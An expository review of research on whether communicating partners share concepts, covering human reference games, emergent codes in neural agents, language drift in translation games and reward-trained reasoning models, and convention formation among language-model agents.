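A partner with a different concept may eventually say something that makes no sense, but people can miss even much more obvious signs that something is wrong. Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, had pairs of strangers chat by text for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. The software connected them four times, for 30 seconds each, to people who were discussing a different cartoon with different people in it. Afterwards, participants had to say whether some of the messages they received had come from someone other than their partner, and could win $3 for the right answer.

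Forty people took part in two versions of the experiment. Between 27% and 42% did not notice that they had received a stranger's messages, depending on the version and on which participants one counts. Some of those who answered correctly may have been guessing, because 6 of 20 people in ordinary conversations wrongly thought that they had received a stranger's messages. Four judges who read the transcripts to look for crossed conversations missed only 5 of 40.

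The crossed messages in this experiment sometimes happened to fit the conversation, so Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, planted messages that could not fit. Each participant saw a picture of six famous people and received one message that contradicted what they knew. In the first study, the message implied that the picture included somebody who was not there, such as Oprah Winfrey, and in the second, that the partner was of the opposite sex, although the two had met before the chat. After Roberts and colleagues set aside unreliable answers, 26 of 68 people had missed the planted message.

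These were idle conversations, and nothing went wrong if a message made no sense. In the maze game, a misunderstanding can leave a gate closed, so players have more reason to pay attention. This fits Clark and Brennan's view that people aim to understand each other well enough for current purposes. People may also have dismissed an odd message as a joke or a slip. But if a third of people can overlook a guest who is not in the picture, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that two partners share a concept of a row.

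### Does talk close the gap?

Talking brings people's ways of dividing things up closer together, and talking to several people may do so more reliably than talking to one. Simon Garrod and Gwyneth Doherty showed this in 1994 with the maze game. As Mills and Healey describe it, some pairs always played together, while members of a small community changed partners after every game. A comparison group kept meeting partners from outside any shared community. The community members were less consistent than the fixed pairs at first, but by the later games they had settled on a single co-ordinate scheme and matched each other better.

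A theory based on priming has trouble explaining this, since fixed partners have the most opportunity to prime each other. Mills and Healey suggest that people who change partners encounter more differences in usage, which they have to resolve. Two people can keep a private understanding of "row" for a long time, but a new partner may not share it. Kondylidis and colleagues' simulated agents also needed a third partner to expose their opposite codes.

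Larger groups may also settle on more predictable categories. In a 2021 study by Douglas Guilbeault, Andrea Baronchelli and Damon Centola, people playing an online game labelled ambiguous shapes from a continuous range, which had no built-in boundaries between categories. People who worked alone or in small groups produced very different sets of categories, while separate large groups arrived at similar ones. The researchers argue that an unusual label can take over a small group by chance, but that a label needs many early supporters to spread in a large group. This favours labels that many people would think of independently, along with the categories that go with them.

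In this game, people's labels showed where they drew the boundaries between shapes, so the experiment measured concepts more directly than counting shared words would. Simulated agents can also align their colour categories by naming colours to each other. But people can agree about the shapes in front of them and still differ about shapes they have not discussed. Marti and colleagues' participants had presumably heard people talk about chickens and whales all their lives, and their concepts still differed.

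Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, question whether concepts need to match at all. They represented each speaker with a computer model of words built from the contexts in which they occur, using a different collection of texts for each model. They then selected the parts of each model that best reproduced people's ratings of how similar certain words are. This improved the fit to those ratings but did not consistently make the models more alike overall. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. The study did not have the models exchange messages or act on them, so it cannot show how much conflict people with different concepts would run into.

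The maze game suggests that the answer depends on the task. Players with different models can cooperate as long as their descriptions lead to the same boxes. They can infer little about each other's models from agreeing on a word, unless a difference would have sent somebody to the wrong place. To find out whether Ben counts the way she does, Ana should ask him to go to a corner rather than the centre.

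## What do the signals of trained agents refer to?

Unlike researchers who study people in the maze game, researchers who build their own agents can look inside them and compare how they sort things. They can also test the agents' words on inputs that no person would ask about. In several such experiments, two agents agreed almost perfectly with each other but sorted things in ways that made little sense to people.

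Most of this work was done between 2005 and 2020 on programs much smaller than today's language models. Later studies have overturned some of its conclusions and confirmed others with better equipment.

### Colour categories with and without names

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, asked whether agents that see the same colours end up with the same colour categories. They simulated populations of ten agents, all with the same colour vision, and showed them chips from a standard set of 1,269 colours. The agents began without any categories and built them by playing a discrimination game alone:

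1. The agent sees four chips, one of which is the topic.
2. It puts each chip in whichever of its categories responds most strongly. A category consists of one or more points in the space of colours, and it responds less the further a chip lies from them.
3. If no other chip falls in the topic's category, the agent has succeeded, and it strengthens that category.
4. Otherwise it creates a new category centred on the topic. Once its success rate reaches 95%, it extends an existing category instead.
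5. All its categories weaken slightly after each game, so it gradually forgets the ones it doesn't use.

After 1,000 games, the agents succeeded almost every time, but their color categories differed. One agent could treat turquoise as a kind of blue and another as a kind of green, and both could still tell the topic from the other chips.

Steels and Belpaeme then added a guessing game for two agents. The speaker finds a category that singles out the topic and says the word it associates most strongly with that category. The hearer looks up the word and points to the chip that best fits its own category for that word. If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer adjusts its categories and vocabulary. After a success, both agents strengthen the category and its link to the word, and weaken competing links. Words can therefore shape concepts,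 because categories grow stronger when they help partners understand each other and fade when they don't.

Steels and Belpaeme measured the average distance between agents' sets of categories, which is zero if the sets are identical. They ran five separate populations with naming and five without.

| | Agents in the same population | Agents in different populations |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination game only | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
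| With naming | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

Without naming, agents' categories were hardly more similar within a population than between populations. With naming, members of a population had almost the same categories and understood each other about 90% of the time. They could still disagree about topics that lay between two categories.

The drop from over 9 to under 1 probably exaggerates the effect of naming. Populations that never met also scored as closer to each other when their members used names, which conversation between them cannot explain. The measure is lower for agents with more categories, so Steels and Belpaeme warn that it is only relative. Comparing the two columns within each row is safer, and it still shows a large effect.

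Agents also came to agree without naming in a version where they inherited their categories and the agents that discriminated best left more offspring, though this took many generations. Colours from real scenes helped agents agree too. In a version with a standard clustering algorithm, categories drawn from photographs varied about half as much between agents as those drawn from evenly spread colours. But they matched human colour categories only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.62 for natural scenes and 0.58 for urban ones, compared with 0.56 for random colours.

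Two populations that each communicate well internally would therefore have trouble understanding each other even if somebody translated their words, because the words divide up the colours differently. Ana and Ben have the same problem when she says "bay 3" and he thinks she means the building next door.

Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected that colours are not typical of categories in general, and that language not only names what both partners are looking at but also lets people learn new categories from instruction. In a commentary published with Steels and Belpaeme's article, David Bimler made the related point that colour-blind people learn from others that red and green are opposites, although the two look similar to them. Agents that only exchange names and point at colour chips cannot learn this.

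### What symbols for photographs seemed to mean

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, replaced the colour chips with photographs of 463 kinds of object, including beavers and bayonets. The sender and receiver were neural networks. In each round, both saw the same two photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender chose one symbol from a list of 10 or 100, and the receiver then picked a photograph. Both received a reward of 1 if it was the target and 0 otherwise. The agents' input was the output of another network that had already learned to recognise objects, rather than raw pixels.

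The pairs succeeded at least 99% of the time, and Lazaridou and colleagues then tried to find out what the symbols meant. They grouped the 463 kinds of object by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They then compared these groups with 20 broad human categories, such as mammals and weapons, by measuring purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. If a symbol covers six mammals and four weapons, six of the ten objects count. The best sender's groups had a purity of 46%, compared with 19% for a random assignment of symbols.

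They also changed the game so that the two agents saw different photographs of the same kinds of object and could no longer rely on the details of a single picture. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose a little, from 41% to 45% in one set-up with 100 symbols. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general properties of the objects rather than low-level visual ones.

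The figures gave only weak support for this. In that set-up, the purity expected by chance rose as well, so the agents' advantage over chance fell from 23 points to 21. With 10 symbols, it rose from 17 points to 19. Some senders also succeeded 99% of the time with only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object. They could do this because they saw both photographs and only had to indicate one. Two symbols meaning "the darker one" and "the lighter one" would often be enough, and neither would stand for a kind of object.

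### Comparing how two agents see the same things

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, re-ran both versions of the game 100 times and examined the agents' internal representations. Each agent turns a photograph into a list of numbers, or vector. Because the agents may use their numbers differently, Bouchacourt and Baroni could not directly compare the sender's vector for a beaver with the receiver's. They instead compared which photographs each agent treats as similar, using a technique from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis.

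Suppose there are three photographs, two of avocados and one of a telephone. The table gives invented similarity scores for each pair, first in the input that both agents receive and then in each agent's own representation. A score of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

| Pair | Input | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two avocados | 0.8 (1st) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.2 (2nd) |
| First avocado and telephone | 0.2 (2nd) | 0.8 (1st) | 0.7 (1st) |
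| Second avocado and telephone | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.1 (3rd) | −0.1 (3rd) |

The analysis compares only the rankings. With n pairs, and d as the difference between a pair's two ranks, the score is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)).

- The sender and receiver rank the pairs identically, so every d is 0 and ρ = 1.
- The input and the sender swap the top two pairs, so Σd² = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

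In this example, the agents agree that the first avocado is more like the telephone than like the other avocado. A researcher who compared the agents only with each other would see nothing wrong.

The comparison used 4,610 photographs, or about 10.6 million pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected the agents' representations to become more like the input, because the input already separates kinds of object well. In the 96 of 100 runs of the original game that succeeded, the similarity score between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but each agent's score with the input was only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the agents were less similar to each other (0.39) and had stayed closer to the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver).

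When the agents saw different photographs, only 19 runs succeeded. The agents in these runs scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input.

Photographs of the same kind of object were, on average, less similar for the agents than in the input. Two avocado photographs with a similarity of 0.82 in the input fell to −0.27 for the sender. A cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against explaining the low score with the input by the agents' ignoring differences within a category. An agent that never has to tell one dog from another could represent all dogs as alike and still have a good concept of a dog. Its similarity rankings would change, but photographs of the same kind of object would become more similar. Training on different photographs reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

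### Talking about noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the agents on vectors of random numbers, which depict nothing. The table shows how often the best pair from each version of the game succeeded, with chance at 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

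The agents' code worked on noise, which they had never seen in training. This alone does not prove that they had no concept of a beaver, because an agent could use object concepts when there are objects and something simpler when there are none. But the photographs of avocados and telephones are evidence against this explanation, since agents with good concepts should not treat a cabin and a telephone as nearly identical.

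In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise vectors was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases, which they took as a sign that the symbols compare the two inputs, like "the darker one". But any successful code must change its symbol when the target changes, including a code that gives each input its own name. If the symbol stayed the same, the receiver would have the same evidence both times and could only guess.

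Together, the results show that the agents agreed with each other about which inputs were alike but did not agree with people. A high success rate can hide that disagreement. Suppose Ana and Ben sorted pallets by the number of nails in the wood. Each would always fetch the pallet the other wanted, and a visitor might decide that one of their words meant "glass" because most glass came on pallets with 40 nails. The visitor would discover the mistake when a new supplier's glass arrived on pallets with a different number of nails.

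The input comes from a network that people trained to sort photographs by object, so it captures only some human distinctions and should not be equated with human concepts either. A low score with it is evidence of drift away from those distinctions, and the avocados make that evidence easier to trust.

### Making the game depend on objects

The simplest remedy is to teach the agents some human words. Lazaridou and colleagues had already tried this by making the sender alternate between playing the game and labelling photographs with their ordinary names. Purity rose to 70%. They then showed people the sender's word with pairs of new photographs, few of which showed anything the sender had a name for, and people picked the right photograph 68% of the time. For example, the sender called a stretch of sea "dolphin", and all ten people who saw that pair picked the sea.

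Changing the game can help without any labels. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, point out that agents can win by inventing a hash code, a short code computed from low-level details such as pixel values, which identifies a picture without describing it. Mihai and Hare randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured the pictures differently for the sender and the receiver, so the agents no longer had the same pixels to compute a code from. Agents that learned to see from scratch in this game captured about as much information about objects as agents that started with a network trained on human labels.

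As with Other-Play in Hanabi, a code stops working if it relies on details that change at random. The game's designer still has to decide which differences should not matter.

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024) repeated the basic experiment with a much newer vision network and messages of several symbols. As the agents learned to communicate, their representations again grew closer to each other and further from the images, and their code again worked on noise. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also note that many papers published after 2018 reported results from such games without checking for this.

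They then tried to prevent the drift directly by adding a penalty to the training objective:

(1 − ρ between the agents) + (1 − ρ between speaker and input) + (1 − ρ between listener and input).

With Bouchacourt and Baroni's scores, the total would be 0.02 + 0.67 + 0.67 = 1.36. Almost all of it comes from the agents' distance from the images. A penalty only on disagreement between the agents would have been 0.02, too small to reveal the problem.

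The penalty kept the agents' representations close to the images without reducing their success. But it did not help them with a harder test that required telling apart pictures such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. They also still did better than chance on noise. The penalty acts only on the representations, so an agent can represent a picture faithfully and still send a signal about some trivial feature of it.

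Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a problem with a popular test of whether a code has structure, which checks whether similar inputs get similar messages. Without the penalty, scores on this test correlated with how closely the agents matched each other (0.84). A rising score may therefore reflect two agents becoming more alike rather than a more language-like code.

### When agents start with English

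These agents invented their symbols, so there was little reason to expect the symbols to have human meanings. Agents that start with English can also stop using it as people do, which researchers call language drift. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) studied this with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and the other sees only the English and translates it into German. Both agents first learned from human translations, then trained together on captions of photographs. During this joint training, the French-to-English agent's reward depended only on the probability its partner assigned to the correct German translation.

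Because the captions also exist in English, Lee and colleagues could measure what happened to the language in the middle. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. They also tried adding two terms to the reward:

log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(image | English).

The β₁ term rewards fluency, as scored by a separate language model. The β₂ term rewards messages that let another program identify the photograph the caption describes.

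| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward for German alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, fluency and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When only the German was rewarded, the score of the English messages fell by more than half. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The original caption described an old man in a black jacket, and the German translation correctly included the man.

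Some words had acquired new referents. One French-to-English agent wrote "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose English caption contained the word "child". Its partner translated "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" as the German for "a child is sitting on a rock". No training text had linked "punk" to children, so the agents must have developed this use together. An English speaker who read the message would recognize the word but misunderstand what it referred to.

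When the fluency model had learned from Wikipedia, fluency alone restored about 60% of the lost English score, and adding images brought this to about 75%. When it had learned from photograph captions instead, fluency alone restored about 85%, and images again added about one point to the score. Images without fluency restored only about 12%. These results suggest that images contribute, but they show that fluency accounts for most of the recovery on this measure.

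The contribution from images is also uncertain. Each score is an average of three runs, and scores often varied by a point or more between runs. Lee and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant, but they compared sentences from only one run of each kind, so their test does not account for variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues' counts of individual words give a better reason to think that images matter. A fluency reward favours fluent English sentences whether or not they are true. Their example is "democracy is a political system", which is fluent even when the subject is two elephants and a lion. In a separate test, they measured how often the agent used a word when the human translation contained it. Adding the fluency reward raised this rate from 57% to 72% for words like "the", but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and lowered it from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding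 images as well raised it to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. They also saw a few swaps like "punk" for "child" in agents with the fluency reward, but none after adding images.

Protecting the English did not have to lower the German score. Each term that Lee and colleagues added to the reward improved both the English and German scores. Freezing the French-to-English agent preserved the English completely, but the German score was lower than when both agents learned and the English drifted.

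### A remedy without images

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, protected the English in the same game without images or a fluency score. Their method repeats a cycle of training and imitation:

1. Copy the current agents. The originals are the students and the copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time, so that they improve at German and their English begins to drift.
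3. Have the teacher that writes English translate a set of French sentences.
4. Train its student to imitate these translations, but only briefly.
5. Let the German student adapt to the new English, and start again.

The method relies on brief imitation. A student that sees a limited number of examples picks up the teacher's regular habits more easily than its odd ones, so useful changes survive and erratic ones tend to disappear. In most cycles, the student's English was more natural than the teacher's, as measured by a separate language model. In a simpler game, when Lu and colleagues let the student copy the teacher's full range of choices for longer, it also copied more of the drift.

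Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German by 12.6 and kept the English at its original level. The agents could still drift, however, and the English deteriorated quickly when Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and went back to ordinary training.

The paper also compares seeded iterated learning with a method that keeps mixing in the original human translations. When those translations were weighted heavily, this method preserved the English better by 1.2 points, but its German score was 3.6 points lower.

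These gains are not directly comparable with those from images, because Lu and colleagues used a different training technique and their agents started from different scores. But they did check whether a program could use the English messages to pick out the right photograph from 20. With seeded iterated learning, the program's accuracy stayed level during training while the English became more fluent. This suggests that the method preserves the links agents already have between words and things. It cannot correct a link that was wrong at the start, because the student learns only from a teacher that began as a copy of the student.

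### Drift in current language models

There is still little direct evidence about today's language models trained together. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists drift as a risk of training language models for reward and suggests ways to keep a model close to its starting point, such as freezing some layers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that training agents to cooperate puts pressure on both their messages and the representations behind them, but its example of agents drifting from human language is Lee and colleagues' translation game, which did not use today's language models.

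The evidence about single models is better. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer and earn a reward only if the answer is right. As with the English in the translation game, the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. In one example, a small model solving a school mathematics problem confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

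Sullivan and Koller define drift as the average over prompts of KL(P ‖ π), where P is the probability that people would produce a given piece of reasoning and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. They prove that drift is bounded when a model learns from fixed examples of reasoning but unbounded when the reward depends only on the answer. In their experiments, training with rewards caused more drift than training on examples when the model could not already solve the tasks.

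They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This doesn't show that readable reasoning must lower performance, because their measure of drift includes more than wording. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. If we count only the answers, a model that is right 99% of the time has drifted by ½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) + ½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01), or about 2.3 bits. At 99.9% it has drifted by about 4 bits, and the drift grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, even if every word of its reasoning is ordinary English.

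Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that this still counts as drift, because a model that follows humanlike wrong reasoning with right answers must be using the reasoning in a new sense. But they don't establish how much a given constraint would reduce reward in practice. In the translation game, the fluency and image constraints improved the German, so constraints can help while a system is still far from its best performance.

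Separate training runs also drifted in different directions, even when they started from the same model and used the same data. Sullivan and Koller warn that one model may therefore be unable to follow another's reasoning. Self-play agents in Hanabi had a similar problem with partners from other runs, but unlike those agents, the models that drifted had no partner to develop a code with.

Agents' signalling conventions can drift even when their weights don't change. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), pairs of agents built on the language model GPT-5.4-mini invented signals for eight objects and relied on a memory of earlier rounds. Their conventions shifted during the game, and their accuracy fell towards the end. In the translation game, by contrast, the partners changed together and kept succeeding, so only a check on the English revealed the drift. Most of the GPT-5.4-mini conditions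 were run only once, so it is too early to say how common this is. The paper suggests telling the sender to treat established meanings as fixed, but did not test this.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes checking referents directly. Agents say whether a term applies to each of a series of events they can all observe, and keep only the terms on which they rarely disagree. They repeat the test from time to time to catch drift. Restricting agents to these terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models.

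Ana and Ben could do the same by walking along the row and asking at each bay whether it is bay 3. But the test measures agreement only among those who take it. Lee and colleagues' two translators might well agree that "punk" applies to a picture of a child, and the word would pass the test unless someone who used it in its ordinary sense also took part.

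## Do language models form conventions with each other and with people?

Language models can agree on a name even when it refers to nothing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents, all copies of one language model, play a naming game. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions but isn't told that it belongs to a group. Because the letters stand for nothing, the agents need a common signal but no shared referent.

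Groups of agents running each of the four models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, settled on a single letter. Groups of up to 200 agents also did this. People had similarly settled on a shared name for a face in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment.

Some letters became the convention more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. This happened even when single agents showed no preference in their first choice. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M with no history picked M 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. After one interaction, they almost always repeated a letter that had succeeded and dropped one that had failed. After two, they no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to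 Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56%. Agents then met M more often and succeeded with it more often, so the small preference grew.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter, to see how many it would take to overturn a settled convention. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, and depended on which letter the group had settled on. The Llama 3 groups had 48 agents, so 2% is about one agent, although the agents in these groups remembered only three interactions. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

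Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and advised repeating any choice that had succeeded. In a *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and they always answered one player. In a group, different pairs succeed with different letters at first, so an agent that stuck rigidly to its first success would hold back agreement. Recognising the game could explain why agents repeat a success, but not why a small minority can overturn one model's convention and not another's.

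These answers also mean that the groups have a convention only in the looser sense. The agents do not know that there is a group, so they lack the common knowledge that Lewis required.

Different models can agree on a name too. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in the naming game and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. It attributes this to models choosing the name that makes up most of their memory, a tendency that is stronger in larger models.

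### Tangrams with GPT-5

Two agents who both say "the dancer" in a reference game still fail if they pick different figures, so copying the majority is not enough. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents, and pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent. Each pair went through the same ten tangrams five times. One player, the director, sent a description of a target figure, and the other, the matcher, chose a figure. Both then saw the target and the choice, and swapped roles. The human players did not know whether their partner was a person.

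| Pair | Accuracy, first pass | Accuracy, last pass | Words per description, first pass | Words per description, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| One of each | 54% | about 70% | not given | about 30 |

The GPT-5 pairs did not understand each other from the start, so they must have learned something during the game. They ended up more accurate than people, but their descriptions hardly got shorter. People relied on analogies such as "the ice skater" in 68% of their descriptions of the figures, while GPT-5 pairs did so in only 5%. Most of their other descriptions listed shapes or combined shapes with analogies.

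Jones and colleagues also measured lexical overlap between successive descriptions of the same figure, as the number of distinct words in both descriptions divided by the number in either. By the last pass it was 0.43 for human pairs, 0.3 for mixed pairs and about twice the human score for GPT-5 pairs. Shortening a description lowers the score. If a director says "leaping dancer, arm raised" and later just "leaping dancer", two of the four distinct words recur and the score is 0.5. Repeating all four words would score 1, although it shows no firmer agreement. GPT-5 pairs therefore scored high partly because they never dropped anything. The low score for mixed pairs is more informative, because they shortened their descriptions less than people did and still reused fewer words.

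In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, be very brief and shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Mixed pairs then wrote messages about as short as those of human pairs. These mixed pairs were slightly more accurate than those with the original prompt, but still much less accurate than human pairs. The new prompt also made GPT-5 seem more human, with 59% of its partners taking it for a person, compared with 12% under the original prompt.

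Pairs of GPT-5 agents with this prompt were brief and very accurate. Jones and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, and they had refined the prompt by watching GPT-5 pairs play, so the prompt had an advantage with such pairs. But the result shows that GPT-5 can shorten a description to a phrase like "leaping dancer" that another copy still understands.

### Baskets with GPT-5.2

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found that pairs of models got worse with practice. The study used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and pictures of baskets, which have no obvious names to tell them apart. In each of four rounds, the director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to pick them out from a larger set. The partners could chat as much as they liked and kept the same roles throughout.

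| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Only the human pairs improved. When GPT-5.2 was the director, it sometimes described baskets in the wrong order after the first round, or described the wrong basket altogether. A person who understands such a description will still place the wrong basket. Part of the decline therefore comes from the director losing track of the target, rather than from a failure to agree on names.

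When people gave the directions, GPT-5.2 confirmed far more than it needed to and tended to bring back details that the person had dropped. One director adopted the model's phrase about the feet of a rabbit-shaped basket and, by the last round, called the basket "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 placed it correctly but mentioned the basket's red eyes again in its reply.

The instructions may have made matters worse. In each round, GPT-5.2 read that feedback from the previous round showed "DIFFERENT baskets", when the same 12 came back in a new order. A model that took this literally had less reason to reuse an old name. The task instructions given to both GPT-5.2 and the human players did not include this sentence.

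Zeng and colleagues also ran smaller tests with pairs of models, with at most two runs of each. With a simpler prompt, accuracy still fell, from 100% to 75%. The main experiment had GPT-5.2's reasoning switched off. With reasoning set to low, medium or high, pairs finished at 92%, 92% and 100%. Zeng and colleagues saw no evidence of common ground in these runs, because accuracy did not rise steadily. But each basket counts for 8.3 percentage points, so a pair that starts at 92% or 100% has almost no room to improve. The runs with reasoning on suggest that much of the decline in the main experiment came from switching reasoning off.

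Pairs of different models did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro finished at 50% whichever model directed, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 finished at 8% with one assignment of roles and 63% with the roles reversed. There were too few runs for the exact figures to be reliable. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, a model could adopt another model's letter without knowing anything about how the other perceives the world, but here adopting another model's phrase for a basket doesn't help a model that can't tell which basket the phrase describes.

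### A control for shared history

Two agents may use the same words without having influenced each other. Ana and Ben would both say "forklift" on their first day together. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the overlap in two models' wording depends on the games they have played together. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a tangram game with 20 coloured pieces and compared them with records of 42 human pairs. Partners chatted until the matcher guessed, then swapped roles if the guess was right.

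The control works by building artificial pairs out of real ones:

1. Take the exchange in which one pair discusses a certain figure.
2. Find an exchange in which a different pair discusses the same figure at about the same stage of its game, preferably with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Treat the two exchanges as if they came from one pair, and measure the overlap in the usual way.

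Both exchanges come from experienced players, but the players in one have never played with those in the other, so any overlap must come from the figure, the task or habits that everybody shares. If partners have developed their own names, real pairs should show more overlap than artificial ones.

In real human pairs, about one in five turns contained a word or phrase that the partners shared, and the odds of a shared expression were almost seven times higher than in artificial pairs. Among GPT-5 agents, the average share of such turns was nearly the same in real pairs (0.979) and artificial ones (0.982). Wang and colleagues conclude that the models succeed without forming conceptual pacts.

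The two figures are a weaker test than they seem, because almost any long message will contain some shared wording. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words or word fragments, compared with 7 for people. Suppose each word has a 5% chance of being a shared one. A turn of 7 words then contains at least one shared word with probability 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, and a turn of 59 words with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Because scores were so close to 1, real pairs could not score noticeably higher than artificial ones. On another measure, which tracks how much shared wording pairs use over time, real model pairs scored slightly higher than artificial ones in the middle of the game.

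In the control, two copies of GPT-5 used much of the same wording without having interacted, so an overlap of 98% would not be evidence of a pact.

Description length gives more direct evidence. Human directors used 29 words to describe a piece the first time they mentioned it and 15 the second time, while GPT-5 used 72 and then 69. The model pairs had fewer chances to settle on names, because the software ended a session as soon as a player revealed a piece's hidden label. Each piece came up an average of 1.7 times per session for models and 3.9 times for people. But this probably doesn't explain the difference, since people had already cut their descriptions by almost half at the second mention.

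### Why the studies disagree about pairs of models

All three studies found that pairs of models do not shorten their descriptions unless somebody tells them to. The studies' accuracy results conflict, and several differences in their designs could explain why.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, off | GPT-5, high |
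| Items | 10 tangrams | 12 baskets, plus extras for the matcher | 20 coloured tangram pieces |
| Roles | Swap after every description | Fixed | Swap after every correct guess |
| Feedback | After every choice | After all 12 baskets | After every guess |
| Accuracy of model pairs | Rises from 56% to 99% | Falls from 92% to 77% | 95% overall, slightly lower late in the game |

Feedback after every choice probably helped the GPT-5 pairs in Jones and colleagues' study. If the matcher picks the wrong figure for "diamond head over a wide triangle" and then sees the right one, it can easily look up that description on the next pass, because the director repeats it almost word for word. In the basket game, a matcher could place several baskets wrongly before being corrected.

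Swapping roles may also help. Under Garrod and Anderson's rule, speakers reuse the scheme they needed to understand their partner. This can only operate fully if both partners describe things, and a matcher who never directs has little chance to propose a scheme.

Neither feature guarantees improvement. Wang and colleagues' pairs had both, yet their success rate fell from 96% on each pair's first 20 targets to about 92% on later ones. Like the basket pairs, they started near the top of the scale, so their success rate had more room to fall than to rise. A game is a weaker test of whether partners learn from each other when their first descriptions are already easy to understand.

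Only Zeng and colleagues varied one of these features on its own, in a few runs with reasoning. Those runs make the reasoning setting a likely cause of the sharp decline with baskets. The reasoning setting cannot explain the slight decline in Wang and colleagues' study, where GPT-5 used its highest setting.

### Why mixed pairs do worse

Jones and colleagues' second prompt made GPT-5 about as brief as a person and brought its mix of analogies and shapes close to the human one, but most of the accuracy gap remained, so long messages are not the main problem.

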